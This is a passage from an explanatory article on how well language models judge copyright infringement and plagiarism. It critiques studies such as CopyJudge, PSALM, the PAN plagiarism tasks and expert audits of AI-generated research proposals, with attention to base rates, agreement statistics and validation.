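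Low human agreement can also hide a model's mistakes. Elangovan and colleagues point out that if two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, even a random third answer must agree with one of them. They tested Claude 3 Sonnet on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Over one full set of sentence pairs, the model's alpha with the human majority was 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 among people. But on the pairs where all the human annotators agreed, the model gave a different answer 11% of the time. The equivalent in a copyright test would be clearing a near-identical chorus, which should worry a court more than siding with the panel's minority in a close case.

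Two statistical tests help formalize the decision to replace human annotators with a model. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each annotator in turn, with some allowance for the model being cheaper, and passes it if it does significantly better than at least half of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) instead proposes checking that the model's agreement with the human annotations is not meaningfully worse than the annotators' own. Both tests make it less likely that a high score reached by chance will be mistaken for success, but they still use human answers as the standard.

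### Consistent and wrong

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, argued that even a model that agrees with people more than they agree with each other might not be a meaningful reviewer. If the model is more consistent but relies on features that only happen to correlate with quality, they wrote, we may be "trading variance for bias". In their data, the best model identified the ideas reviewers had rated highly with 53.3% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for other human reviewers and 50% for guessing. Those models date from 2024, but the argument matters more now that a judge such as GPT-5.5 can score above human agreement.

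Variance here means that different people err in different directions, and bias means that the errors go in the same direction. One juror may give too much weight to Cole's badger and another to the herring, but a panel of twelve partly cancels out these errors. Suppose a model relies mainly on color and texture. In an ordinary test set, copies usually share their originals' color and texture, so the model's judgments match people's very well. But it would consistently clear Cole's collage and every other copy in a new medium. Averaging repeated runs would not help, because each run has the same bias.

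Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) warn in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* that people and models may appear aligned simply because similar biases affect both. For example, both might penalize AI-made pictures.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, question what such scores measure. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. Researchers mostly defend LLM judges by showing that their scores correlate with human ones, but that works only if the human scores are valid. Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of three papers that asked models to rate the "fluency" of news summaries and compared the results with the same well-known set of earlier human ratings. One paper wrote its own definition of fluency, one gave none, and one used the original but confused it with "disfluency",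 a speech disorder. A copyright study would make the same mistake if it compared jurors' answers on whether Cole had infringed with a model's rating of how similar the two books looked.

Models may also replace the prompt's criteria with their own, or let their score on one criterion affect their score on another. A test of legal judgment is especially prone to this because good writing can make an opinion seem well reasoned.

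Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts, and candidates for membership must write a judgment in a practical exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models take it under exam conditions. The official committee marked the models' work out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. Karp and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis and had it mark the same work.

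| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee's mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a smaller Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The committee's highest and lowest marks were 29 points apart, while GPT-4o's were only 5 points apart. Their marks were closest for language and style. For the use of legal provisions, the committee gave every judgment 0 out of 30, and GPT-4o gave every judgment 28. The committee had found irrelevant and even nonexistent provisions in the judgments, although the prose looked professional at first glance.

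The correlation between the two columns of marks is nevertheless about 0.80, which many studies would present as strong agreement. Correlation is unaffected if one grader's marks are higher by a constant amount or span a narrower range, so it can be high even though GPT-4o passed all three candidates and the committee failed them all. Three scripts and one older grader are too few to establish how often this happens or whether a late-2026 model would do the same, but the result is a reason for studies to compare pass/fail decisions as well as report the correlation.

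### What a test on similarity disputes should report

Researchers should first state whether they are comparing the model with a court's verdict, the panel's majority or the split of opinion within the panel. They should also report the legal question and the evidence given to the people and the model. For yes-or-no verdicts, the counts of true and false positives and negatives are more useful than any single score, because readers can calculate the base rate, accuracy, F1 and kappa from them. Researchers should also report the score a model would get by always answering yes.

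The human figures should cover the same disputes, split into unanimous and divided ones, and jurors should be able to say that either verdict would be reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compared five commercial models as judges of toxic language. The usual method forces people to choose one answer and treats the combined result as correct. It selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one the researchers chose by allowing for several defensible answers.

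Confidence intervals should reflect the number of separate disputes, because fifty people who judge ten pairs of books still provide evidence about only ten pairs. A study should also report the model's name and version, the date, the prompt and the results of repeated runs, since the same model can give different verdicts on the same pair.

Studies that use a model to estimate how common infringement is need one more step. Suppose 10% of the pictures in an online library infringe, and a model flags 90% of the infringing ones (its sensitivity) but correctly clears only 70% of the others (its specificity). It will flag 36% of the library. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend measuring both rates on a sample that people have labeled and then correcting the total:

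corrected share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.36 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.10, the true share. This corrects the overall share but doesn't identify which pictures were wrongly flagged, and it assumes that the people who labeled the sample have settled their disagreements. Each model also needs its own measured error rates. Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that using one set for two models can make the worse one appear better.

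## Can models judge whether a picture or a story copies another?

Researchers have built systems in which a language model works through a copyright question in stages, as some courts do. *CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that reads images and text, to decide whether AI-generated pictures infringe earlier ones. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) did something similar for fiction with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. Both report high scores, but neither took its reference answers from a court, a jury or a panel of lawyers. On the largest set of pictures, CopyJudge did only slightly better than a program that never finds infringement.

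### How CopyJudge compares two pictures

CopyJudge is modeled on the abstraction-filtration-comparison test that American courts developed for software. Suppose the original is Reyes's watercolor of Otto hanging jars of fireflies along the lighthouse rail, and the picture accused of copying it is Cole's collage of Bramble doing the same.

In the abstraction step, GPT-4o receives both pictures and a prompt to break them down into "abstract concepts", such as composition, themes, color palette, textures and any unusual elements. For Reyes's picture, it might write that a small animal stands on a curved balcony, a row of glowing jars leads toward a dark lamp, and the paint is blue and gold.

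Filtration uses a separate GPT-4o call to identify which of the described elements copyright probably does not protect, including generic concepts, common patterns, functional features and anything from the public domain. GPT-4o then writes out what is left for each picture. This step should remove the storm and the lighthouse, but it should probably keep the jars on the rail.

Next, three copies of GPT-4o score the pair. Each sees the pictures, the remaining elements and example pairs that people have scored, three for each level of a six-level scale. It returns a similarity score from 0 to 1, a confidence score, and an explanation of why the case is or isn't likely infringement. Each copy then reads the other two answers and may change its own. If the scores for Otto and Bramble started at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the copy that gave 0.4 might raise its score after reading that the jars follow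 the same curve in both pictures. The debate ends when the three scores are close enough, or after five rounds.

A final GPT-4o call reads the whole exchange and gives one score. If that score is above a fixed threshold, CopyJudge classifies the picture as infringing. The process took an average of 88.7 seconds per pair, mostly for the debate, compared with 12.3 seconds for a single call.

Liu and colleagues assume that whoever made the second picture had access to the first, so their system deals only with improper appropriation. Even there, it departs from the law in some ways. They describe abstraction as a way to set aside superficial features and concentrate on the concepts that convey a work's essence, whereas a court abstracts to find the concepts so that it can exclude them. The model is also prompted to score how similar the remaining elements are, but high similarity is not always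 infringement. For the legal standard, the paper cites *Roth Greeting Cards v. United Card Co.* (1970), the source of the phrase "total concept and feel". That approach conflicts with filtering out elements one by one.

### The result on 4,000 image pairs

The main test used D-Rep, a collection of 40,000 image pairs that Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Image Copy Detection for Diffusion Models*. Each pair has a picture from the web and one that the image generator Stable Diffusion made from a prompt similar to the web picture's title. Ten trained labelers rated how much of the original the generated picture copies, from 0 (nothing) to 5 (everything). Liu and colleagues counted a rating of 4 or 5 as infringement and ran CopyJudge on the 4,000 pairs reserved for testing.

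They also built two small test sets, one of cartoon characters and one of famous artworks, and ran several older methods for comparison. LPIPS uses features from a neural network to measure how different two images look. SSCD is trained to match originals with edited copies. PDF-Embedding is Wang and colleagues' own method, trained on the other 36,000 D-Rep pairs. The table gives accuracy and F1 as percentages. Its last two columns show what a program would score by giving every pair the same answer.

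| Test set and measure | LPIPS | SSCD | PDF-Embedding | CopyJudge | Always "infringing" | Never "infringing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Rep, accuracy | 26.85 | 43.65 | 79.90 | 75.67 | about 26.8 | about 73.2 |
| D-Rep, F1 | 42.29 | 44.37 | 57.10 | 51.04 | about 42.3 | 0 |
| Cartoons, accuracy | 56.67 | 58.33 | 61.67 | 91.67 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Cartoons, F1 | 68.29 | 70.59 | 71.60 | 90.91 | 66.67 | 0 |
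| Artworks, accuracy | 66.67 | 90.00 | 81.67 | 93.33 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Artworks, F1 | 67.74 | 90.32 | 80.70 | 92.86 | 66.67 | 0 |

The D-Rep figures in the last two columns follow from the weakest methods' scores. LPIPS and two others all had an accuracy of about 27% and an F1 of about 42%, which is what a method would get by calling nearly everything infringing. Such a method finds every infringing pair, so its recall is 1, and its precision equals the base rate, p. Its F1 is therefore:

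F1 = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

Rearranging gives p = F1 ÷ (2 − F1), which for LPIPS is 0.4229 ÷ 1.5771 = 0.268. This agrees with its accuracy of 26.85%, because a method that flags every pair is right only about the infringing ones. So about 1,072 of the 4,000 test pairs must count as infringing. A program that never found infringement would be right about the other 2,928, or 73.2%. CopyJudge's accuracy of 75.67% is only 2.5 percentage points higher, or about 99 pairs.

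The ratings for the full collection suggest a similar base rate. Wang and colleagues report that 17.61% of the 40,000 pairs received a 4 and 6.94% received a 5, or 24.55% in total. The test pairs seem to include a slightly higher share of close copies than the full collection.

With the base rate known, CopyJudge's accuracy and F1 are enough to reconstruct its verdicts, apart from small rounding errors.

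| | People rated it 4 or 5 | People rated it 0 to 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyJudge: infringing | 507 | 408 | 915 |
| CopyJudge: not infringing | 565 | 2,520 | 3,085 |
| Total | 1,072 | 2,928 | 4,000 |

CopyJudge missed more than half of the pairs that people had rated 4 or 5, and 45% of the pairs it flagged had lower ratings. Its Cohen's kappa is about 0.35, so it agreed with the labelers more than chance would predict. The same calculation gives PDF-Embedding a kappa of about 0.44, but PDF-Embedding was trained on 36,000 labeled pairs, while GPT-4o was given only a handful of examples.

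Liu and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximize F1, not accuracy. Another threshold might have put CopyJudge further ahead in accuracy of the program that never finds infringement. The choice also explains why the weakest methods flagged nearly everything. A method that can barely tell infringing pairs from the rest gets its best F1 by flagging every pair. If the researchers chose the thresholds using the test pairs, every F1 score in the table is somewhat inflated, like the best-cutoff results in the music study.

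### Replication and infringement

Even a perfect score on D-Rep would not show that a model can judge infringement. Wang and colleagues explicitly set aside the copyright dispute, and their labelers rated replication without first excluding ideas, stock scenes or anything else that copyright does not protect. A model that correctly excluded those elements, as the law requires, would sometimes disagree with the labels.

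The base rate also depends heavily on the cutoff. The most common rating was 3, just below the level that counts as infringement, and 25.54% of all pairs received it. If a 3 counted too, the base rate would double to about 50%. The ratings near the cutoff are also uncertain. Each labeler judged about 4,000 pairs and set aside roughly 600 doubtful ones for a group vote, so one person alone decided about 85% of the labels. We therefore cannot tell how often two labelers would have agreed on a typical pair, or compare CopyJudge's kappa with human agreement.

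Some errors that Liu and colleagues publish show how replication and infringement differ. In one pair, both images show a colorful cobblestone street. The human rating was 1, but the CopyJudge score was 4.0, the level that counts as infringing. According to GPT-4o's explanation for this score, the pictures probably showed a common cultural scene, which "diminishes the likelihood of copyright infringement". The explanation contradicted the score, so a judge who read only the score would have missed the better legal argument.

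People gave another pair the highest rating, 5, but CopyJudge gave it 2.0. GPT-4o described the two pictures as showing the same person, first in a formal portrait and then in a relaxed pose, with different clothes and lighting. If that description is accurate, the low score may fit copyright law better than the human rating does, because copyright does not cover a person's face. Liu and colleagues count the pair as a failure and attribute such errors partly to poor recognition of real people. They also found that the system was too sensitive to particular compositions. It gave 4.3 to two pictures of a yellow brick road leading to a city, which people had rated 2.

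### Cartoon characters and famous paintings

CopyJudge did far better on the two smaller sets. Liu and colleagues chose ten characters, including Mickey Mouse, Hello Kitty and Batman, and ten well-known artworks. For each one, they had three image generators make pictures, then picked one picture per generator that they considered infringing and one that they did not. Each set therefore contains 60 images, half of them infringing.

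CopyJudge was right about 55 of the 60 cartoon images and 56 of the 60 artworks. The F1 scores show that all nine errors were infringing images it failed to flag. PDF-Embedding, the best method on D-Rep, got only 37 of the cartoon images right. This is good evidence that a general model can adapt to a new kind of copying when a specialized one cannot. The artworks provide weaker evidence, since SSCD got 54 right, only two fewer than CopyJudge.

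With 60 images, the 95% confidence interval for the cartoon result runs from about 82% to 96%, and this is probably too narrow because it treats six pictures of Mickey Mouse as unrelated disputes. The researchers themselves decided which pictures infringed. They could choose among generated images and needed only one of each kind per generator, which probably favored clear examples. One picture they classed as non-infringing is an abstract kaleidoscope pattern, paired with Raphael's *The School of Athens*. A harder one is a muscular green fantasy warrior, compared with the Hulk. GPT-4o correctly treated green skin and muscles as common in the genre and pointed to the different clothes and weapons.

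A larger problem with the artwork set is that most of the paintings are long out of copyright, including the *Mona Lisa*, Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus* and Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring*. Even a close copy of these doesn't infringe the painter's copyright. CopyJudge's filtration prompt instructs GPT-4o to discard elements that come from the public domain, which for these paintings should mean everything. If GPT-4o had followed that instruction, it would have found no infringement in the copies and scored much worse. The 93.33% therefore measures how well the system recognizes a famous picture in a new version. In one successful example, GPT-4o supported a finding of likely infringement by citing "the iconic nature of the original artwork", which has no bearing on whether a painting is still in copyright.

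### Which steps helped

Liu and colleagues removed parts of CopyJudge to find out what each contributes, and tested what remained on 200 random D-Rep pairs, five times each. The figures after the ± signs show how much the results varied.

| What GPT-4o was given | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The pictures and the question only | 73.70 ± 0.68 | 42.44 ± 1.08 |
| Plus debate | 75.00 ± 1.14 | 43.48 ± 1.57 |
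| Plus abstraction and filtration | 76.50 ± 1.70 | 44.79 ± 2.30 |
| Plus examples scored by people | 76.50 ± 1.14 | 48.35 ± 1.53 |
| Abstraction, filtration and debate | 77.50 ± 1.70 | 47.62 ± 1.81 |
| Everything | 78.50 ± 2.00 | 51.70 ± 2.19 |

If the 200 pairs had the same base rate as the test set, GPT-4o alone was about as accurate as a program that never finds infringement, and its F1 was about the same as that of a program that flags every pair. The complete system improved accuracy by 4.8 percentage points and F1 by 9.3.

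The examples raised F1 the most, by almost six points, compared with a little over two for abstraction and filtration. They came from the D-Rep training pairs and show how its labelers used their scale. They make GPT-4o agree better with those labelers, but they contain no law. The legal steps raised accuracy by 2.8 points, or between five and six pairs out of 200. That may be a real improvement, but all five runs used the same 200 pairs, so they show how stable the system is on those pairs, not how well it would do on others.

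Debate added the least when tested alone. All three participants are the same model with the same instructions, so if GPT-4o tends to overrate similar compositions, they will probably agree on the same error. Dividing a task among several agents can even make results worse. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Noe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested the unrelated task of reading partly hidden British traffic signs, a chain of three specialized GPT-4o agents averaged 3.41 out of 10, while a single agent averaged 4.94.

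### Labels from artists and lawyers

Legal experts helped label the pictures in Jia, Huang and colleagues' *From Imitation to Innovation* (2025), but the labels were for whether an AI-generated picture deserves its own copyright, not whether it copies another. Five artists and legal experts scored candidate images from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept the 542 with an average above 4 as protected works. For the unprotected class, professionals in art and copyright law screened thousands of generated images, and the researchers selected 1,278 that clearly didn't qualify.

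On its own, GPT-4o agreed with these labels 42% of the time, and Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL each agreed 34% of the time. A program that always answered "no copyright" would be right about 70% of the time, if the two classes were spread evenly across the six kinds of art in the test. All three models did badly even though the researchers had kept only clear cases.

Jia and colleagues then gave GPT-4o more information through their system, ArtBulb, which groups pictures by style and compares a creator's AI images with a reference collection of 364,297 artworks by 2,785 artists. It checks whether the images have a consistent style that differs from everyone else's and whether they match the creator's prompts. With this information, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 86% overall, and from 50% to 87% for pictures in the style of children's books. Ten legal experts and artists also rated its explanations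 at 3.70 out of 5, up from 2.05.

The improvement shows how much a model's answer can depend on the comparison material. An illustrator who had read hundreds of picture books would know whether Reyes's way of painting fireflies is unusual, but somebody who had seen only two pages would have to guess. The improvement doesn't show that the model understood copyright better, because the researchers had made distinctive style a condition of protection, and ArtBulb measures style, which copyright does not generally protect. A court comparing two particular pictures would also want to know what one had taken from the other, and it couldn't learn that from a style group.

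The study used 19 infringing images from real legal cases. Five legal professionals tried ArtBulb on them and gave it an average of 4.50 out of 5 for its interface, clarity, detail and practical advice. These ratings measure usability, not how often the system's verdict matched the court's. None of these picture tests measures agreement with decided cases, as the music study did for 40 disputes. GPT-4o is an old model by the standards of late 2026. A newer one would probably recognize people and places more reliably, but a better score against D-Rep's labels would still only show that it detects replication better.

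### PSALM's questions about stories

Stories add a difficulty because a writer can copy a plot without repeating a sentence. Scharrenberg and Sun built PSALM (Probing Stylistic Appropriation by Language Models) because the usual checks on AI-generated text mainly look for matching words. Its ten *evaluators* each compare a source text with a new one. Six measure similarity in writing style, narrative voice, character, plot, scene sequence and world-building. The other four cover possible defences. Three of these assess whether the new text is a parody, a pastiche (an open imitation of another's style) or a quotation, and the fourth looks for *scènes à faire*, the stock elements that a genre or setting makes almost unavoidable.

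In each evaluator, GPT-5-nano answers roughly six sub-questions separately, choosing one of five levels for each, from "clearly different or opposite" to "identical or near-identical". It then receives those answers in a further prompt, with a weight for each, and chooses one overall level. PSALM converts that level into a score of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1.

The plot evaluator suits the two picture books well. The sub-questions and the order of the weights in the table come from PSALM, but the answers are invented to show how the evaluator works.

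| Sub-question | Weight | *Otto* and *Bramble* | Possible level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which events happen, and what causes them? | Highest | The lamp fails, jars of fireflies go up, the boats come home, a fish appears on the step | Near-identical |
| How is the whole story built? | Highest | One rescue, followed by a quiet morning scene | Very similar |
| How does the conflict grow? | Medium | A dark lighthouse puts the boats in danger | Very similar |
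| What are the turning points? | Medium | An animal finds a substitute for the lamp | Near-identical |
| How does the story handle time? | Lower | Both run in order, as most picture books do | Near-identical |
| How do the threads come together? | Lowest | The rescue earns a gift | Very similar |

GPT-5-nano would probably choose "very similar" or "near-identical" overall, for a score of 0.8 or 1. Under the prompt, it must take the weights into account but need not calculate a weighted average, so the last step is another holistic judgment. Scharrenberg and Sun chose the weights heuristically, drawing on court decisions and literary theory. Events count for more than general plot functions because courts have cared more about a specific chain of incidents than about a story ending with a reward.

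The other evaluators could give the same two books very different scores. The writing style evaluator weights vocabulary and sentence structure most heavily, at 20–25% each, and tone at about 5%. Cole's four borrowed sentences might hardly affect that score if he wrote the rest in his own way. For the character evaluator, the otter and the badger share a role but perhaps few habits, and PSALM gives roles little weight by design. The *scènes à faire* evaluator should classify the storm as a stock element, but probably not the fireflies. In PSALM, a person decides what the scores mean together.

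A European court might not ask the same questions. Scharrenberg and Sun describe EU infringement in terms of substantial similarity and list overall impression among the factors courts weigh, although the Mio and konektra ruling had already rejected overall impression as the deciding test. PSALM's sub-answers could still be useful under that ruling, because they can identify particular elements that reappear in the second book, such as the jars. The final score is less useful, because it combines those elements into a general level of similarity and could hide small but recognizable copying, such as the four sentences. The framework bases its *scènes à faire* evaluator largely on American decisions, including one from 1930.

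### How far PSALM's validation goes

Scharrenberg and Sun wrote 50 pairs of texts to test PSALM. Each evaluator had five pairs, one meant to represent each level, and they ran every pair five times. Each evaluator gave the intended level in at least 92% of its 25 runs, and most errors were one level off.

The only larger errors came from the character and pastiche evaluators, on pairs that the researchers had written to score 0.8. GPT-5-nano underestimated the similarity of nearly parallel characters, and it classified a stylized homage as strong pastiche in some runs and weak imitation in others. These errors matter because people are more likely to fight over borderline pairs like these than over identical passages. A lawsuit over Bramble, for example, would depend on whether he is a new character or just Otto made into a badger.

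The reference answers are the levels the researchers had in mind when they wrote the pairs. The test shows that GPT-5-nano can usually identify the intended level and distinguish it from neighboring ones. It cannot show whether a lawyer would have placed the pairs at the same levels, or at what score a court would find infringement. Scharrenberg and Sun write that legal experts still need to validate the relationship between PSALM's scores and findings of infringement.

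Their main experiment does not settle this either. They trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, on passages from modern translations of pre-1900 Dutch fiction, then asked it for similar scenes. Training raised the average style score of its English output against one group of works from 0.18 to 1.00. But simple measures of word overlap also rose from 0.05 to 1.00, so the trained model was mostly reproducing the passages, which any competent reader would have noticed.

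The model then went through *unlearning*, further training intended to make it forget those works. Exact copying disappeared, and two standard measures of word overlap fell to between 0.15 and 0.20. PSALM still scored style and narrative voice at about 0.25 to 0.35 on average, and it rated some pairs as very similar or near-identical in character or world-building. These pairs might show non-literal copying that a word-matching program would miss, or GPT-5-nano might have overrated generic resemblance. Without human ratings of the same texts, there is no way to tell which.

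The experiment also exposed a problem with how the evaluator scores the quotation defence. When the trained model copied passages word for word, the quotation score rose from near zero to between a third and a half of the maximum, because GPT-5-nano treated copied text inside a new story as something like a quotation. Although the evaluator checks purpose and attribution, it still gave plain copying partial credit as a defence, so it would be risky to use without a lawyer reading the passages.

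### Other comparisons of stories

Unlike PSALM, the earlier system AIStorySimilarity (Chun, 2024) has had its scores compared with human ones. According to Scharrenberg and Sun, its correlation with human annotations was between 0.72 and 0.85 for plot and character. It describes how alike two stories are by comparing the meaning of their events, characters and themes, but does not separately assess stock elements or legal defences. If Cole had retold Reyes's plot entirely in his own words, AIStorySimilarity would rate the books as very similar, while PSALM would give a high score for plot and a low one for style. PSALM's separate scores are more useful to a court, and even a high correlation with human annotations would not establish how much similarity counts as infringement.

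*Echoes in AI* (2025) asks whether a given plot element from one story occurs in another, a narrower question that people may find easier to answer consistently. The researchers gave GPT-4 and human judges the same prompt, and GPT-4's answers tracked the human ones better than existing similarity measures did. The prompt can also specify how close a match must be, which is hard to do with similarity scores based on numerical representations of a text. For Cole's book, a lawyer could ask separately about "an animal makes a light" and the more specific "an animal hangs jars of fireflies on the rail." However, repeating the method across many stories takes a lot of computation. Measuring how unusual the plot of one 500-word story is took 910 calls to the model.

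A similar procedure might help with filtration. Someone could ask a model for a thousand stories about a broken lighthouse lamp and count how many use fireflies in jars. If almost none did, that would be some evidence that the device isn't stock. But AI-written stories are a poor sample of what human authors might invent. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) used an automated measure of narrative similarity to compare stories by ten models and by people. When the starting point was a model's story, a human-written story was the closer match only 9.2% to 16.8% of the time. An idea common among human authors could therefore look rare in the model's thousand stories. The opposite mistake is also possible. If Reyes and Cole had each asked a chatbot for a plot, they might have received much the same one without either having seen the other's book.

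## Can models judge plagiarism of text, code and ideas?

The tests on pictures and stories gave the model both works, but a plagiarism committee often starts with only one. If nobody at Ben Cole's college has heard of *Otto Minds the Lamp*, somebody must find it among all the picture books in print before the committee can ask whether Cole borrowed too much without credit. The first task is *retrieval*, a search through many documents for a possible source. The second is a judgment about credit, which depends on the customs of the field, the rules of the assignment and how the resemblance came about.

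A system can be good at finding a possible source but bad at judging plagiarism, or the reverse. A search program might rank Reyes's book first because both texts mention fireflies and jam jars, but that ranking doesn't show whether illustrators may retell a story. A language model might give a sensible opinion on two books it has just read, but fail to name Reyes's book from memory.

### Finding the source

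Someone can copy a work without reusing its wording. In Times Higher Education's *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing*, a journal editor describes more than 20 manuscripts that seemed to be AI rewrites of published studies. Their structure, methods and even tables closely followed the originals, but their text similarity was abnormally low, so a program that looks for shared wording would have passed them.

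Recent search methods do better than that. Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, report on a competition in which teams traced the sources of 200 fake research papers. Four language models had written the fakes, each by merging two to four real papers. The teams searched a collection of 100,000 articles, and the organizers measured, among other things, recall in the first ten results:

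recall at 10 = true sources among the first ten results ÷ all true sources

The best system averaged 0.85, compared with 0.58 for BM25, a standard keyword method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The winning team combined BM25 with a neural search for similar meaning and looked up each sentence of the fake paper separately. Single sentences worked better than longer passages, probably because one sentence tends to draw on one source. Keywords remained useful because papers in physics and computer science contain many technical terms that survive paraphrasing, far more than a picture book does.

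The 0.85 figure comes from fakes that the organizers filtered. Two models scored each fake for how well it preserved traces of its sources, and a third, GPT-5.4, chose the final set, favoring papers whose sources were recoverable but not obvious. A real plagiarist has no reason to preserve any trace, so the organizers made a second, unfiltered collection, in which one model merged three papers in a single step. They doubted whether some of these papers contained enough traceable material to count as plagiarism, and did not use this collection as the main test.

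The filtered set still contained one fake paper. It was about digital health and mental well-being, but its two supposed sources were about turning stories into video and a type of image-recognition model. Every system scored zero on it, and the organizers concluded that the model had made the paper up. The competition's reference answer is the list of papers in the prompt, so it doesn't show how much of their content appeared in the output or whether a committee would object.

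The previous year's competition provided both the source and the suspicious document. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (2025) reports that the organizers' model-based programs matched each suspicious paragraph with the closest one in the source and classified the pair as plagiarism if their similarity exceeded a cutoff tuned on training data. A rule like this treats a paraphrase the same whether or not it has a footnote, though a committee would look for the footnote first.

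Searching for ideas is harder than searching for passages. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection*, argue that finding similar papers and then checking them isn't enough, because two texts can share an idea without resembling each other. They used a large model to train a smaller search program to find papers with similar ideas. The smaller program beat the alternatives on their collections of marketing and language-technology papers.

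### What experts found when they looked for copying

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to presume that 50 research documents written by AI were plagiarized and to look for the sources. Most of the documents came from a research agent (a program that searches the literature and drafts proposals) that Si and colleagues built in 2024. Earlier studies had instead asked experts how novel and feasible such proposals were.

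Twelve experts each received five proposals in their own area and judged the three closest to their expertise, 36 in total. The other 14 documents were examples from Si and colleagues and from the AI Scientist project. Gupta, a thirteenth expert, judged these with one of the twelve. Reading a document and searching for its sources often took more than an hour.

The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the proposed method matched existing work step by step, and a 4 meant that a significant part of it came from earlier papers without credit, which is sometimes called mosaic plagiarism. A 1 meant that the proposal was completely novel, and only two documents received it. Gupta and Pruthi counted 4s and 5s as plagiarism, then asked the source papers' authors whether they agreed. After that check, 12 of the 50 documents (24%) still counted as plagiarism. Including unverified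 claims, the total was 18 (36%). According to the abstract of the published version, another 32% partly overlapped with earlier work.

The original authors often thought the experts' scores were too high. According to Gupta and Pruthi's replies to their peer reviewers, these authors lowered the score by one point in 33.3% of cases and by two or more in 22.2%. One reviewer therefore wanted two or three independent experts for each proposal. Gupta and Pruthi answered that more experts would probably have found more copying, so 24% is a lower bound. They have a point, since the original authors saw only the flagged cases and could not report sources the experts had missed. But a second expert might also have rejected some of the first expert's claims. With 50 documents, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 37%.

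The study also had no human-written proposals for comparison. When a reviewer objected, Gupta and Pruthi used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to search old peer reviews of human-written papers for complaints of plagiarism. The rate of serious complaints ranged from 0.8% to 6.3% across four conferences in 2016 and 2017. This comparison is weak because those reviewers had not been told to presume plagiarism, and Gupta and Pruthi themselves argue that reviewers overlook copying unless they look for it.

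Their case study supports that argument by tracing the method in one AI-written proposal to an earlier paper, a connection that reviewers assessing novelty had missed. It was not the only such case. In exploratory work, Gupta read ten examples from the two earlier projects and initially gave six of them a score of 4 or 5. Si and colleagues' reviewers had rated AI-generated ideas as more novel, on average, than human ones.

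Presuming plagiarism can help an expert find a source, but it may also lead the expert to overrate a resemblance, much as Balganesh and colleagues' participants rated images slightly more alike when told of copying. Unlike those participants, the expert also has to name a source, which others can then read. Gupta and Pruthi compare the task to searching a program for bugs, where someone who assumes that bugs exist will find more and can then prove that they are real. The comparison holds for finding the source but less well for deciding whether it is plagiarism, because running a program can confirm a bug, while nothing comparable confirms that a borrowed method needed a citation.

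If an LLM judge is asked only how novel a proposal is, it too may overlook copying, so it needs the same instructions as the experts it is compared with.

### Detectors with and without the source

Gupta and Pruthi then tested automated detectors on 480 proposals that a GPT-4o agent had deliberately plagiarized, each from a single paper. They tested a GPT-4 model and a Claude model with the source paper supplied, with a search of the Semantic Scholar database instead, and with neither. They also tested OpenScholar, which searches the scientific literature, and Turnitin, a commercial text-matching service that many universities use. The models were adequate only when given the source paper. Turnitin and OpenScholar, which were not given it, were also inadequate.

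This suggested that retrieval was the bottleneck. The 2026 competition shows that retrieval is now less of a bottleneck, at least when the collection is known to contain the source and the fake is a full paper with many technical terms. A short proposal that borrows one idea from anywhere in the literature gives a search program much less information for finding the source.

The accuracy reported when models had the source paper is also less impressive than it sounds, because all 480 proposals were plagiarized. It measures only how often the models caught plagiarism, and a program that always answered "plagiarism" would have scored 100%. The test can't show how often a model would wrongly accuse someone who had only worked on the same problem. To measure that, researchers would have to add honest proposals, each paired with the most similar earlier paper.

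### Do two proposals share an idea?

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on the narrower question of whether two proposals, or a proposal and a paper, contain the same idea. The researchers used the model as a judge to study whether AI agents propose the kind of research that people go on to publish.

The judge compares summaries rather than full documents. Another model first summarizes each abstract in five parts, covering the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. It leaves out results and any names the researchers invented for their own work. GPT-5.6 Luna then judges whether the two summaries are substantially the same on each part, and finally whether the whole idea is the same. Its instructions are to ignore differences in wording and not to treat a shared topic, dataset or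 general family of techniques as enough for a match. The whole idea can match only if both the problem and the approach do.

Three people trained in the field, from a master's student to a PhD in computer science, answered the same questions about 40 pairs of summaries on automated research. Zhong and colleagues compared the judge's answers with the majority answer of the three, and ran the judge five times on the same pairs.

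| Part of the idea | Pairs the judge called the same | Agreement among the judge's five runs | Agreement between the judge and the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
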